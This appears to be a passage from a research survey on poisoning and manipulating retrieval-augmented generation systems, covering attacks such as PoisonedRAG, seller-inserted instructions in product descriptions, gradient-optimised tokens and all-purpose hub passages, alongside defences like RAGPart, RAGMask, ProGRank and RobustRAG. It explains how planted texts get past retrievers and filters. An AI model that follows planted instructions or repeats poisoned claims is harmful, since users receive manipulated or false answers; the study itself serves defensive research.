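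An attack that divides its passage into two segments can also fail because many RAG systems cut documents into shorter chunks before storing them. If the cut falls between the segments, the retriever may return the one that resembles the question without the one that carries the claim. *Confundo* (2026) argues that researchers have often overlooked chunking by testing on very short documents, and that existing attacks work only when the system doesn't need to split the text.

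*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attacks get past each stage of a shopping assistant. In these attacks, sellers edit their own product descriptions so that the assistant will recommend their products. The retriever picks ten products, a reranker keeps the best five, and a language model recommends three of those. Qwen3-8B served as both the reranker and the generator. For 200 queries per retriever, each attack started from the product that the reranker had originally ranked tenth.

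Researchers had previously tested such attacks on the assumption that the retriever would always return the edited description. Only the last column of the table uses this assumption. The figures are for a dense retriever.

| What the seller adds | Retrieved | Passed on by reranker | Recommended | Recommended if retrieval is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction | 68.0% | 25.5% | 17.5% | 46.0% |
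| A model-written review | 95.0% | 61.5% | 47.0% | 58.5% |
| Model-written reasoning | 98.5% | 72.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Text refined by a model over many attempts | 87.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Tokens chosen by gradient (three attacks) | 75.5–79.5% | 3.5–6.5% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.5–2.5% |

The fixed instruction shows the conflict most clearly. It works well on a language model that receives it, but it is unrelated to what the shopper wants. Adding it diluted the description, and almost a third of the edited products dropped out at the first stage. With BM25, about half dropped out.

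The model-written reasoning serves both goals. It tends to repeat the shopper's query several times, which raises its score with both retrievers, and it also argues for the product. It was the only one of the four written attacks that did better when it had to pass the retriever. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to write relevant and persuasive text, as an honest seller would.

The order of the products can also affect the reranker and the generator in opposite ways, though this conflict is smaller. When Yin and colleagues moved an edited product from sixth to tenth place in the list, the reranker was more likely to favour it, but a generator given the same list directly was less likely to recommend it.

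Of the seven attacks, the gradient-based ones are the closest to adversarial examples, and they did worst. They failed even when retrieval was guaranteed, and most of them failed at the reranker. Yin and colleagues explain that these attacks optimised the text for the generator's task and not for reranking. Yet the reranker and the generator were the same network with the same weights, so text that exploited a general flaw in that network should have helped with both tasks.

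The text did not work reliably on the generator either. With both retrievers combined, only 44 of these products reached the generator, and it recommended 15 of them, or 34%. Picking three of the five products at random would have given each a 60% chance of being recommended. The attacks had optimised their tokens for a particular prompt, and the pipeline changed which other products appeared in that prompt and in what order.

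These results all come from one kind of search and one fairly small model, and better gradient attacks might be more effective. Song and colleagues' small edits succeeded far more often, but in passages that already contained the false answer.

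## Is a model that repeats a planted falsehood suffering from an adversarial example?

Suppose someone asks who runs OpenAI, and the retriever returns five passages saying that Tim Cook left Apple for the job. The language model answers "Tim Cook". A careful person who knew nothing about the company and had only those passages would say the same, especially if told to answer from them. An adversarial image fools a classifier without changing what the picture shows, whereas the planted passages change the evidence that a good reader is supposed to respond to.

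A reader can reasonably abandon a correct answer after reading a passage that contradicts it. Suppose the reader is 80% sure of the answer, or odds of 4 to 1, and judges that such a passage is ten times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong. The odds become 4 to 10, so the reader's confidence falls to 29% and they should switch. Five independent passages of this kind would lower the odds to 4 to 100,000, but five texts from a single author should count for little more than one.

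This objection concerns only the last step, in which the model reads the passages. Those passages may have reached the prompt through text that no person would find relevant. In *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack for controversial topics, adding optimised text to the front of documents that argued for one side to get them into the retriever's top three. A language model that then summarises one side of the debate may be reading accurately, and the mistake lies in the selection of documents. Biased selection can influence people too. Chen and colleagues cite Robert Epstein's finding that biased search results can shift voters' preferences.

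The model may also miss cues that a person would notice, such as a joke or a claim that contradicts common knowledge. Showing this requires comparing the model with people who read the same passages.

### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, built an attack around the two steps. Zou and colleagues posted the first version in February 2024, and most of the language models they tested date from 2023. (The Zou behind Greedy Coordinate Gradient is a different researcher.) The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and each planted text has to meet two conditions:

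- the retriever must return it among the top *k* results for the question;
- the language model must give the false answer when this text is its only context.

The second condition describes exactly the situation in the objection, a reader with nothing but a false document.

The attack meets each condition with a separate piece of text. GPT-4 writes a false passage of about 30 words, and the attacker checks whether a language model repeats the false answer after reading it. If not, GPT-4 writes another. Two or three attempts were usually enough. For the retrieval condition, an attacker without access to the retriever puts the question in front of the passage. An attacker with access can optimise that opening text using the method from *HotFlip*.

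Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million, and the system retrieved five. Across three collections and eight language models, the version that copies the question succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. Their comparison with simpler attacks is more informative about the cause. These results are for NQ, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model:

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved texts | False answer given |
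|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Optimised gibberish, after Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question, then false passage | 96% | 97% |
| Optimised text, then false passage | 100% | 97% |

The gibberish exploits the retriever's weakness most directly, but it filled the prompt without producing the false answer. The false passage alone produced that answer more than two-thirds of the time. On HotpotQA it succeeded every time, so the attack there required only writing a falsehood on the right subject. Optimising the opening text gave no higher success rate than copying the question, and a passage that opens with a question and then answers it would look relevant to most people.

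The success rates may be slightly too high, because an attempt counted as a success if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, point out that a model can mention a planted answer without endorsing it. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's replies by hand, the attack's success rate on NQ fell from 97% to 92%.

### Stronger models and more evidence

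With five planted texts and only five places in the prompt, there is almost no room for accurate texts. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts, so that about a tenth were false, the attack's success rate fell to 41%.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on ten newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On NQ, the version that copies the question succeeded 54% to 76% of the time. The drop from 97% is a poor measure of progress in models, because a language model judged the answers this time and the researchers suspect that different model settings also contributed.

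The newer models still answered between 21% and 38% of the questions correctly. In the benchmark's standard set-up, planted texts filled 96% of the places, so many of those correct answers probably came from the models' training. *Architecture Matters* (2026) acknowledges that correct answers under attack in its tests of GPT-5-mini may also come from training rather than from good assessment of the passages.

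Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested the effect of more evidence by adding texts with the correct answers to the collections. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the attack's success rate on NQ fell from 62% to 11% after a medium number of additions and to 3% after a large number. Planted texts made up 48% of the retrieved texts after the medium number and 19% after the large one. Some of the fall therefore came from retrieving fewer planted texts, but after the medium number of additions the model must often have received planted texts without repeating their false answers.

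The wording of a planted text still matters when correct texts are present. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack designed to work with only one planted text per question. In the benchmark, one variant succeeded 50% of the time on the medium version of NQ, although planted texts made up only 40% of the results.

Retrieving more texts helps only if some of them are useful. On the original NQ, most attacks remained highly effective when the number of retrieved texts rose from 5 to 30, because the collection held few correct texts and the added ones were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded versions, retrieving more texts brought in more planted ones, but most attacks did not become more successful.

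Some later models respond to conflicting evidence by not answering, which avoids repeating the falsehood but still doesn't give the user the right answer. In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), GPT-5-mini mostly abstained under five kinds of poisoning, while open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often followed the planted text.

Greater ability can also make a model easier to deceive. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads a falsehood over linked documents, so that a model reaches the false conclusion only by combining them. Larger models were misled more often, which the paper attributes to smaller ones often failing to make the connection. This fits the objection well, since the larger models went wrong by following an argument that smaller ones missed.

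### One false document about health

In most of these experiments, retrieval and reading vary together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, by Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, isolates reading by giving documents directly to the model. This is close to the control that Song and colleagues' study of small edits lacked. The researchers used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy.

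Each question came with helpful documents, which agree with the medical consensus, and harmful ones, which contradict it. People had written both. The researchers also used adversarial documents that a language model had produced in six ways, for example by reversing the facts in a helpful document or by writing a false one from scratch. The table shows how often the answer agreed with the consensus when the model read a single document and the question was neutrally worded:

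| Document | GPT-4.1, other health | GPT-5, other health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Facts reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| False, from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

These failures are not adversarial examples by the definition used for images, because nobody optimised the documents against the models that read them, and the documents were written from scratch rather than made by slightly changing an existing input. The models still gave wrong answers to questions they usually got right without any document, and such errors could be serious for a patient.

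A model that repeats a planted falsehood may still be showing poor judgement. GPT-5 resisted 43% of the harmful documents on general health but only 3% of those written from scratch, though both kinds argued for the wrong answer. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the documents written from scratch are more fluent and confident. Such text may persuade people too, but the researchers did not ask people to answer from the same documents.

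They also varied whether the user's question leaned towards the truth, was neutral or leaned against the truth. For the true claim that the drug Dupixent treats eczema, a user leaning towards the truth said that a doctor had recommended it and asked how it works, while a user leaning against it expressed disbelief and asked the model to agree. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health was 92.5% when the question leaned towards the truth, 88.9% when it was neutral and 66.7% when it leaned against the truth. With a harmful document, the figures were 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6%.

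Amirshahi and colleagues say that this order holds across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. When given a helpful document about COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time if the question leaned towards the truth and 95.8% if it leaned against the truth.

### What makes a model follow a passage?

A model's prior knowledge matters, but its accuracy without documents is a poor guide to how well it will resist a false one. Without a document, GPT-5 did about as well on questions about COVID-19 as on questions about other topics. After reading a false document written from scratch, it answered 31% of the COVID-19 questions correctly and 3% of the others. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. The false documents also differed between the two sets, so some may have been less convincing.

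A single helpful document restores only part of the lost accuracy. On general health questions that leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time after reading only a false document written from scratch. Adding a helpful document raised its accuracy to between 39% and 45%.

This result is harder to justify than the sharp drop in accuracy with one document. If two documents of equal weight contradict each other, their effects should cancel out, leaving the reader with their original belief. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer 92.5% of the time with no documents, but less than half the time with one helpful and one false document. It seems to have given the false document more weight than the helpful one, or to have largely disregarded the answer it would have given without them. Some of the replies may only have been noncommittal, which would also count as a failure to match the consensus.

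When most of the passages agreed, GPT-4.1 usually followed them. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, it often answered every question correctly. With two helpful passages and eight false ones written from scratch, its accuracy on general health was about 4%, even when the question leaned towards the truth. Following the majority is sensible when the passages come from independent sources, but they are not independent if an attacker wrote most of them. If the prompt contains only the text of the passages, neither a model nor a person can check who wrote them.

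The order of the documents made less difference. In the three comparisons that Amirshahi and colleagues quantify in their discussion, GPT-4.1 did six to eight percentage points better when the helpful document came second, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The test with eight segments against two gives little evidence about order, because the majority always came first.

There is less evidence on apparent authority. Tran and colleagues describe AuthChain, an attack that plants self-contained chains of evidence with signals of authority. The health questions that mention a doctor also appeal to authority, but they change the user's apparent belief too, so they can't isolate the effect of mentioning the doctor.

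### Lies, jokes and instructions

A planted falsehood works by giving the model bad evidence, while an embedded instruction works by getting the model to follow text it should only read, whether or not that text makes a false claim.

Two public cases involved no attacker. In May 2024, BBC News reported that Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the search results, had advised people to use non-toxic glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The advice appeared to come from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. The retriever had found text on the right subject, and nobody had edited that text to mislead a machine. The system misread a joke that almost any adult would have recognised. Because the cause was ordinary web content, the failure is closer to natural noise than to an adversarial example.

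AI Overviews also told people that geologists recommend eating one rock a day, a claim from the satirical site *The Onion*. This is the same misreading, but retrieval probably contributed more because few serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat.

The objection better fits the false posts about invented people in *The RAG Paradox*. A person searching the web would also have had little reason to doubt them, so this was deception.

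## What do attempted defences show about the cause?

A defence can test an explanation for a model's weakness. If it removes the supposed cause and little else, and the weakness disappears, the explanation gains support. Li and colleagues tested whether crowded embeddings make a retriever sensitive to typos. They spread the embeddings out, and the retriever remained just as sensitive. Most defences are less informative, because they change several things at once or block an attack without fixing the flaw it exploits. Any harm to normal retrieval also matters, since a retriever that returned nothing would resist every attack.

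### Training on altered inputs

Ordinary training reduces a network's average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

*minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]*

Here θ stands for the weights, *f_θ(x′)* for the network's output, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the loss. *S(x)* is the set of allowed changes, such as every version of a query with one typo. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the inputs the attack found.

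Suppose a query has three permitted spellings: the correct one, with a loss of 0.2, and two misspellings, with losses of 0.5 and 2.0. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the correct spelling, 0.2. Training on random spellings minimises the average loss, 0.9, and adversarial training minimises the largest loss, 2.0.

The method gives no guarantee about changes outside *S(x)*. Also, with text, training can only estimate the maximum by searching, so a network trained against a weak search may still fail against a better one.

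Adversarial training worked on Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, but its success doesn't show why the network was vulnerable. The training might have made the network ignore non-robust features, or it might have reduced superposition, as it did in Gorton and Lewis's toy models.

Typo-aware training of retrievers usually uses the simpler method of random typos. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) generated 40 misspelt versions of each training query. They trained the retriever to score passages the same way for the misspelt and correct versions, and to distinguish each query from similar queries that need different passages.

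They tested it on MS MARCO with generated typos, and on DL-Typo, a set of 60 real misspelt queries with corrected versions. For MS MARCO they used MRR@10, which scores each query as 1 divided by the position of its first relevant passage (or 0 if none is in the top ten) and averages the scores. Each cell shows the score with typos, then the score with correct spelling. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that builds each word's embedding from its letters.

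| Network and training | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | DL-Typo, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, correct queries only | 0.143 / 0.331 | 0.276 / 0.682 |
| BERT, misspelt queries added | 0.227 / 0.334 | 0.398 / 0.682 |
| BERT, full method | 0.260 / 0.336 | 0.432 / 0.673 |
| CharacterBERT, correct queries only | 0.162 / 0.321 | 0.268 / 0.643 |
| CharacterBERT, full method | 0.288 / 0.332 | 0.529 / 0.673 |

On MS MARCO, the full method reduced the performance BERT lost to typos from 57% to 23%, without making it worse on correctly spelt queries. BERT's depth did not change, so depth cannot explain the part of the loss that disappeared. Most of the gain came from adding misspelt queries to the training data.

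The results also test whether typos do harm by breaking words into misleading pieces. Using letters instead of pieces as input reduced the loss only from 57% to 50% on its own, but to 13% when combined with typo training. Splitting words therefore seems to matter, but less than the absence of typos from the training data.

Adding more misspelt queries would not close the remaining gap. Raising the number of misspelt versions per query from 1 to 20 improved BERT's score on queries with typos from 0.251 to 0.260, and using 60 gave no further gain.

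The 23% may also understate the loss, because the same five typo generators produced the training and test queries. On the real typos in DL-Typo, BERT still lost 36%. DL-Typo has only 60 queries and uses a different measure, so training on the same generators may not explain the whole difference. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* likewise used one tool to make its training and test typos. A later study, *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024), also trained on generated typos and checked its results on the same 60 real queries. Tasawong and colleagues did not test synonyms, paraphrases or typos chosen to do the most harm, so their results cover only a small part of the weakness.

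### Splitting and masking documents

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tried to stop poisoned documents at the retriever without retraining it. They poisoned irrelevant documents by adding text that made the retriever return them.

RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of an honest document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. It works in four steps:

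1. Split every document into fragments, for example five.
2. Embed each fragment separately.
3. Average the embeddings of every possible group of, say, three fragments. Five fragments give ten groups, so each document now has ten vectors.
4. Search the collection ten times, using a different group each time, and keep the documents that appear most often in the results.

If an attacker has poisoned two of the five fragments, nine of the ten groups contain at least one poisoned fragment, but only three contain both. If averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment enough to make it harmless, the document is retrieved in at most three of the ten searches.

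A control run tested whether the protection came from averaging embeddings. It used the same fragments, groups and voting, but joined each group's text before embedding it. On FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents, gradient-chosen tokens got a poisoned document into Contriever's results for 95% of queries. Joining the text first reduced this only to 76%, while averaging separate embeddings reduced it to about 1%. The attack therefore seems to depend on a few tokens changing how the encoder represents all the text around them.

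RAGPart's averaging also hurt retrieval of relevant documents more than joining the text first did. Contriever found at least one relevant document for 58% of queries without a defence, 52% when the text was joined first and 36% with RAGPart. Some of the protection may come from making every document's match with the query less precise.

RAGMask looks for the words responsible for a match. It retrieves extra documents, hides a short run of tokens in each one and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity falls by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes those tokens. It repeats this along each document, then ranks the shortened documents again.

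The table shows results for NQ, which has 2.7 million documents. The attack uses a language model that Pathmanathan and colleagues trained to paraphrase a document so that the retriever returns it. "Honest" is the share of queries for which the retriever returns at least one relevant document when there is no attack. RAGPart used groups of three.

| Retriever | Attack success: none / RAGPart / RAGMask | Honest: none / RAGPart / RAGMask |
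|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% / 6% / 8% | 78% / 54% / 69% |
| ANCE | 79% / 3% / 8% | 55% / 18% / 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% / 7% / 4% | 94% / 76% / 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% / 5% / 7% | 69% / 49% / 59% |

RAGPart cut honest retrieval by a third on average, and RAGMask cut it by almost a fifth, although Pathmanathan and colleagues say that the defences preserve utility. RAGMask's attack results also come from a setting that hid ten tokens at a time, while its honest retrieval results come from one that hid a single token at a time.

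In a separate test on FiQA, RAGMask hid ten tokens at a time and deleted any tokens whose removal lowered the similarity by more than 0.01. Attack success fell from 95% to 7%, and honest retrieval fell from 74% to 66%. With the threshold at 0.1, honest retrieval stayed at 74%, but the attack still succeeded 49% of the time. Honest documents evidently depend on a few influential words too.

Both defences also worked against an attack that copies the query into a document. On NQ with Contriever, the attack's success rate fell from 78% to 3% with RAGPart and 4% with RAGMask. Copying also works on BM25, so these results provide little evidence of a flaw specific to neural networks.

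The results for the weaker gradient attacks need similar caution. These attacks initially succeeded only 18% of the time on NQ with multilingual E5, because the search stopped after 30 rounds. After 100 rounds they succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, but still 2% or less with either defence.

Neither defence can reliably stop a document that the retriever would return without any added text. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Mount Everest is in Spain, which closely matches a question about where Everest is. They argue that either a later stage must deal with such falsehoods or developers must retrain the retriever on hard negatives, passages that look relevant but are not. Tran and colleagues cite recent evidence that carefully chosen hard negatives can improve robustness.

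### Looking for unstable matches

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests a more specific idea, that optimised passages match a query through a few fragile signals. The paper connects this idea to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. If the idea is right, small random disturbances should disrupt a poisoned passage's match more than an ordinary one's.

ProGRank recalculates the similarity between a query and a passage several times, 20 in the main tests. Each time it hides some of the passage's tokens, switches off random parts of the network, or does both. It also calculates a gradient *g*, which here shows how the similarity would respond to changes in a small set of the retriever's weights. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

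*consistency = |average of g| / √(average of |g|²)*

Identical gradients score 1. Suppose instead that a fragile signal appears in only half of the runs, so that half give (1, 0) and the other half give (1, 2). The average is (1, 1), with length √2, and the average squared length is 3, so the consistency is √2/√3, or about 0.82. ProGRank subtracts a penalty for low consistency and another for runs whose gradients are far from the average. The penalties count most for passages with high scores.

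Poisoned passages tended to receive larger penalties, as the idea predicts. Yin, Qi and Cheng tested three attacks on HotpotQA, NQ and MS MARCO. A language model judged that the planted answer appeared, on average, in 76% to 91% of replies without the defence and in none with it. Each query had only 50 clean passages to search, so these figures may not hold for a collection of millions.

With ProGRank, systems under attack often still failed to give the correct answer, and their accuracy averaged 38% to 45%. On clean data, the answer score on HotpotQA (the overlap with the reference answer) fell from 0.440 to 0.304 when ProGRank was used. The score fell slightly on MS MARCO and rose slightly on NQ, but both results varied widely between runs.

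Yin, Qi and Cheng don't claim that every poisoned passage is unstable. An unpoisoned passage that matches a query through one rare name might also be unstable, since hiding the name would remove the match. The results therefore fit both an explanation based on non-robust features and a simpler one, in which any match that depends on a few words is fragile.

### Refusing hubs at the door

A poisoned passage aimed at many queries has to sit close to many of them, and a defender can measure this before the passage enters the collection. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, used 5,571 test vectors, mostly real queries, which they call sentinels. For each sentinel *qⱼ*, they recorded the similarity *τⱼ* of the tenth-closest document. A new document *d* gets the score

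*h(d) = share of sentinels for which sim(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ*

Pathak and Sharma measure the share of sentinels whose top ten a document would enter. They set the limit at about four sentinels so that 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. The system holds any document above the limit for review.

Pathak and Sharma tested their hub detection method on 100,000 financial and medical documents. At the main setting, it caught every hub that they had placed directly in the vector space. It caught an average of 91% of hubs made from actual tokens, but 79% in the worst of five runs. It also wrongly flagged 86% of natural hubs, the documents that ordinary queries retrieved most often, compared with about 1% of random documents and general overviews. Hub scores alone could not separate an attacker's hub from a popular document, so they suggest also checking where a document came from.

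In another simulation, the attacker targeted one topic and tried to keep the hubs out of the results for others. When the attacker made no attempt to hide the hubs, they reached the top ten for 93% of the topic's queries, and the test caught them all. With more effort to hide, they reached 25% of the queries and the test caught 92.5% of them. Most hubs escaped detection only when they reached just 7% of the queries. Hubs that reached more of the target queries were thus easier to detect, which supports the geometric account of why all-purpose passages work.

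Pathak and Sharma attribute this link to anisotropy. If all queries crowd together, a passage that moves towards one topic also moves towards the others, so a separate test for each topic adds nothing. Separate tests added nothing with any of five encoders. But the encoders differed greatly in crowding, and if they are right, the least crowded should have gained the most. The general test also worked worst on the most crowded encoder, E5-large, where it caught 58% of the topic hubs. Crowding may contribute, but it doesn't account for this pattern.

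*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) scans collections for hubs that are already in them. In two sets of about 5,000 images, the 10 most suspicious items included 9 of the 10 planted hubs, and the top 20 included all 10. In another test, 15 harmless hubs filled the review list, so the scan missed all 10 hubs aimed at single topics. Scanning one topic at a time found them. This only partly conflicts with Pathak and Sharma's result, because the scanner flagged a fixed number of items, while the admission test used a fixed score threshold.

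Neither method targets passages written for a single query, such as those that GASLITE put in first place, because these passages don't need to be hubs.

### Reading passages separately

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), changes how the system uses retrieved passages but not how it retrieves them. In ordinary RAG, one passage can affect how the language model interprets the others. RobustRAG instead has the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. One version then extracts keywords from these answers and keeps those that appear in enough of them. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

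Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and the retriever returns five passages. Three give the answer as Everest, one is irrelevant, and one, planted by an attacker, gives it as Fuji. The model answers from each passage separately, which produces three votes for "Everest", one for "Fuji" and one empty answer. If keywords with fewer than two votes are discarded, only "Everest" remains. The attacker can repeat "Fuji" a hundred times in the passage or tell the model to ignore other sources, but the passage still controls only one answer, so it can add at most one vote to any keyword.

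Two planted passages could defeat this protection by giving "Fuji" the two votes it needs. Requiring three votes would block "Fuji", but "Everest" would then fail if a planted passage displaced one of the three genuine passages that name it.

RobustRAG can use such reasoning to calculate a guaranteed minimum quality for the answer, given a question, a set of retrieved passages and a number of corrupted passages. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, wherever they appear in the results and however much the attacker knows. If a planted passage could push a borderline keyword above the limit, the guarantee must cover the final answer both with and without that keyword.

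On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions. It might still resist an attack on the rest, but this isn't guaranteed. In tests with actual attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. Xiang and colleagues mainly studied one corrupted passage among ten, using language models from 2023.

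The certificate holds only if useful, uncorrupted passages outnumber corrupted ones, so it gives no guarantee when planted texts fill the prompt, as they did in the main PoisonedRAG tests. Pathmanathan and colleagues also object that each passage must be enough to answer the question by itself, and that running the model once per passage takes a lot of compute. The first requirement is a serious problem for questions that combine facts from several documents, though grouping passages may help.

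Later systems try to relax these limits. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples passages by rank or reliability, and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several subsets of three passages from eight retrieved ones and combines their internal representations. Most of the 56 possible subsets are clean if one of the eight passages is poisoned (35, or 62.5%), but not if two are (20, or 36%).

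Another approach uses the model's own knowledge alongside the retrieved passages. AstuteRAG, one of the systems that *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses for comparison, first prompts the model to generate relevant information without the passages. It then groups this information with the passages that agree with it and answers from the more reliable information. This could help when most of the passages are planted, provided the model learned the right answer in training.

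### An attacker who knows the defence

An attack designed for an undefended system searches for text that raises the original score. A defence changes the score, so the old text may fail even though other text would succeed. A fair test therefore lets the attacker search again with the defence in place. This search is the inner maximisation in adversarial training, and a failed search gives only a lower bound on the damage a better search could do. Several published filters have been less effective under such tests.

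A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly. It detects a side effect of one search method, and an attacker can still succeed with a method that avoids this side effect. When Pathmanathan and colleagues added gradient-chosen tokens to NQ documents to attack Contriever, the documents' average perplexity rose from 143 to 989. Their paraphrasing attack produced documents with a perplexity of 74, lower than that of the originals.

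Yin, Qi and Cheng tested attacks built to evade ProGRank, and these attacks succeeded no more than 3.4% of the time on average. However, they also developed ProGRank, and an outside team might find better attacks. Habler and colleagues, by contrast, made their test hubs without using knowledge of the detector.

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that evading RAGPart would require a fragment with an unusually long vector, which they consider hard to produce. But Ben-Tov and Sharif had already made passages whose vectors were much longer than normal in Contriever, one of the retrievers that RAGPart protects. An attacker could also optimise the text of all five fragments against the averaged score. One of the attacks on RAGPart spread its tokens through the document, but optimised them for the undefended retriever.

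### Geometry, training data or pipeline?

Vulnerability to typos and vulnerability to all-purpose passages seem to have different main causes. Changing the training queries and objective closed about 60% of BERT's gap between misspelt and correct queries, whereas reducing the overall crowding of vectors in a newer retriever closed none of its gap. Typo training also changes the geometry, because it works by moving the vector of a misspelt query closer to that of the original. For typos, the position of individual queries appears to matter rather than how crowded the whole space is.

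For all-purpose passages, the evidence favours geometry as the cause. Hubs were retrieved for fewer queries as they moved away from the other queries, and scoring by cosine removes the advantage of long vectors. The control run for RAGPart points to a more specific cause, which is that an encoder lets a few tokens dominate a document's single vector. These results don't show whether different training data would produce a geometry that is harder to exploit.

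RobustRAG is the best evidence that pipeline design contributes to the vulnerability. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged but has the model read each passage separately and then combines the answers by vote, so one bad passage does far less damage. Voting works against any minority of planted passages, whether they exploit a flaw in the network or just contain false claims, so its success is better evidence of how an error reaches the final answer than of why the model made it. Longer reasoning also changes how a system uses a model, but developers often train models for it, so its effect is harder to attribute to pipeline design.

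RAGMask and ProGRank are consistent with several causes of the vulnerability because they penalise matches that depend on a few words. Such matches could come from non-robust features, a compressed vector or ordinary keyword matching. A better test would include accurate passages that match through one rare name and false passages that nobody has optimised for retrieval. If the defences demoted the accurate passages but not the false ones, they would be detecting dependence on a few words, whether or not an attacker wrote the passage.
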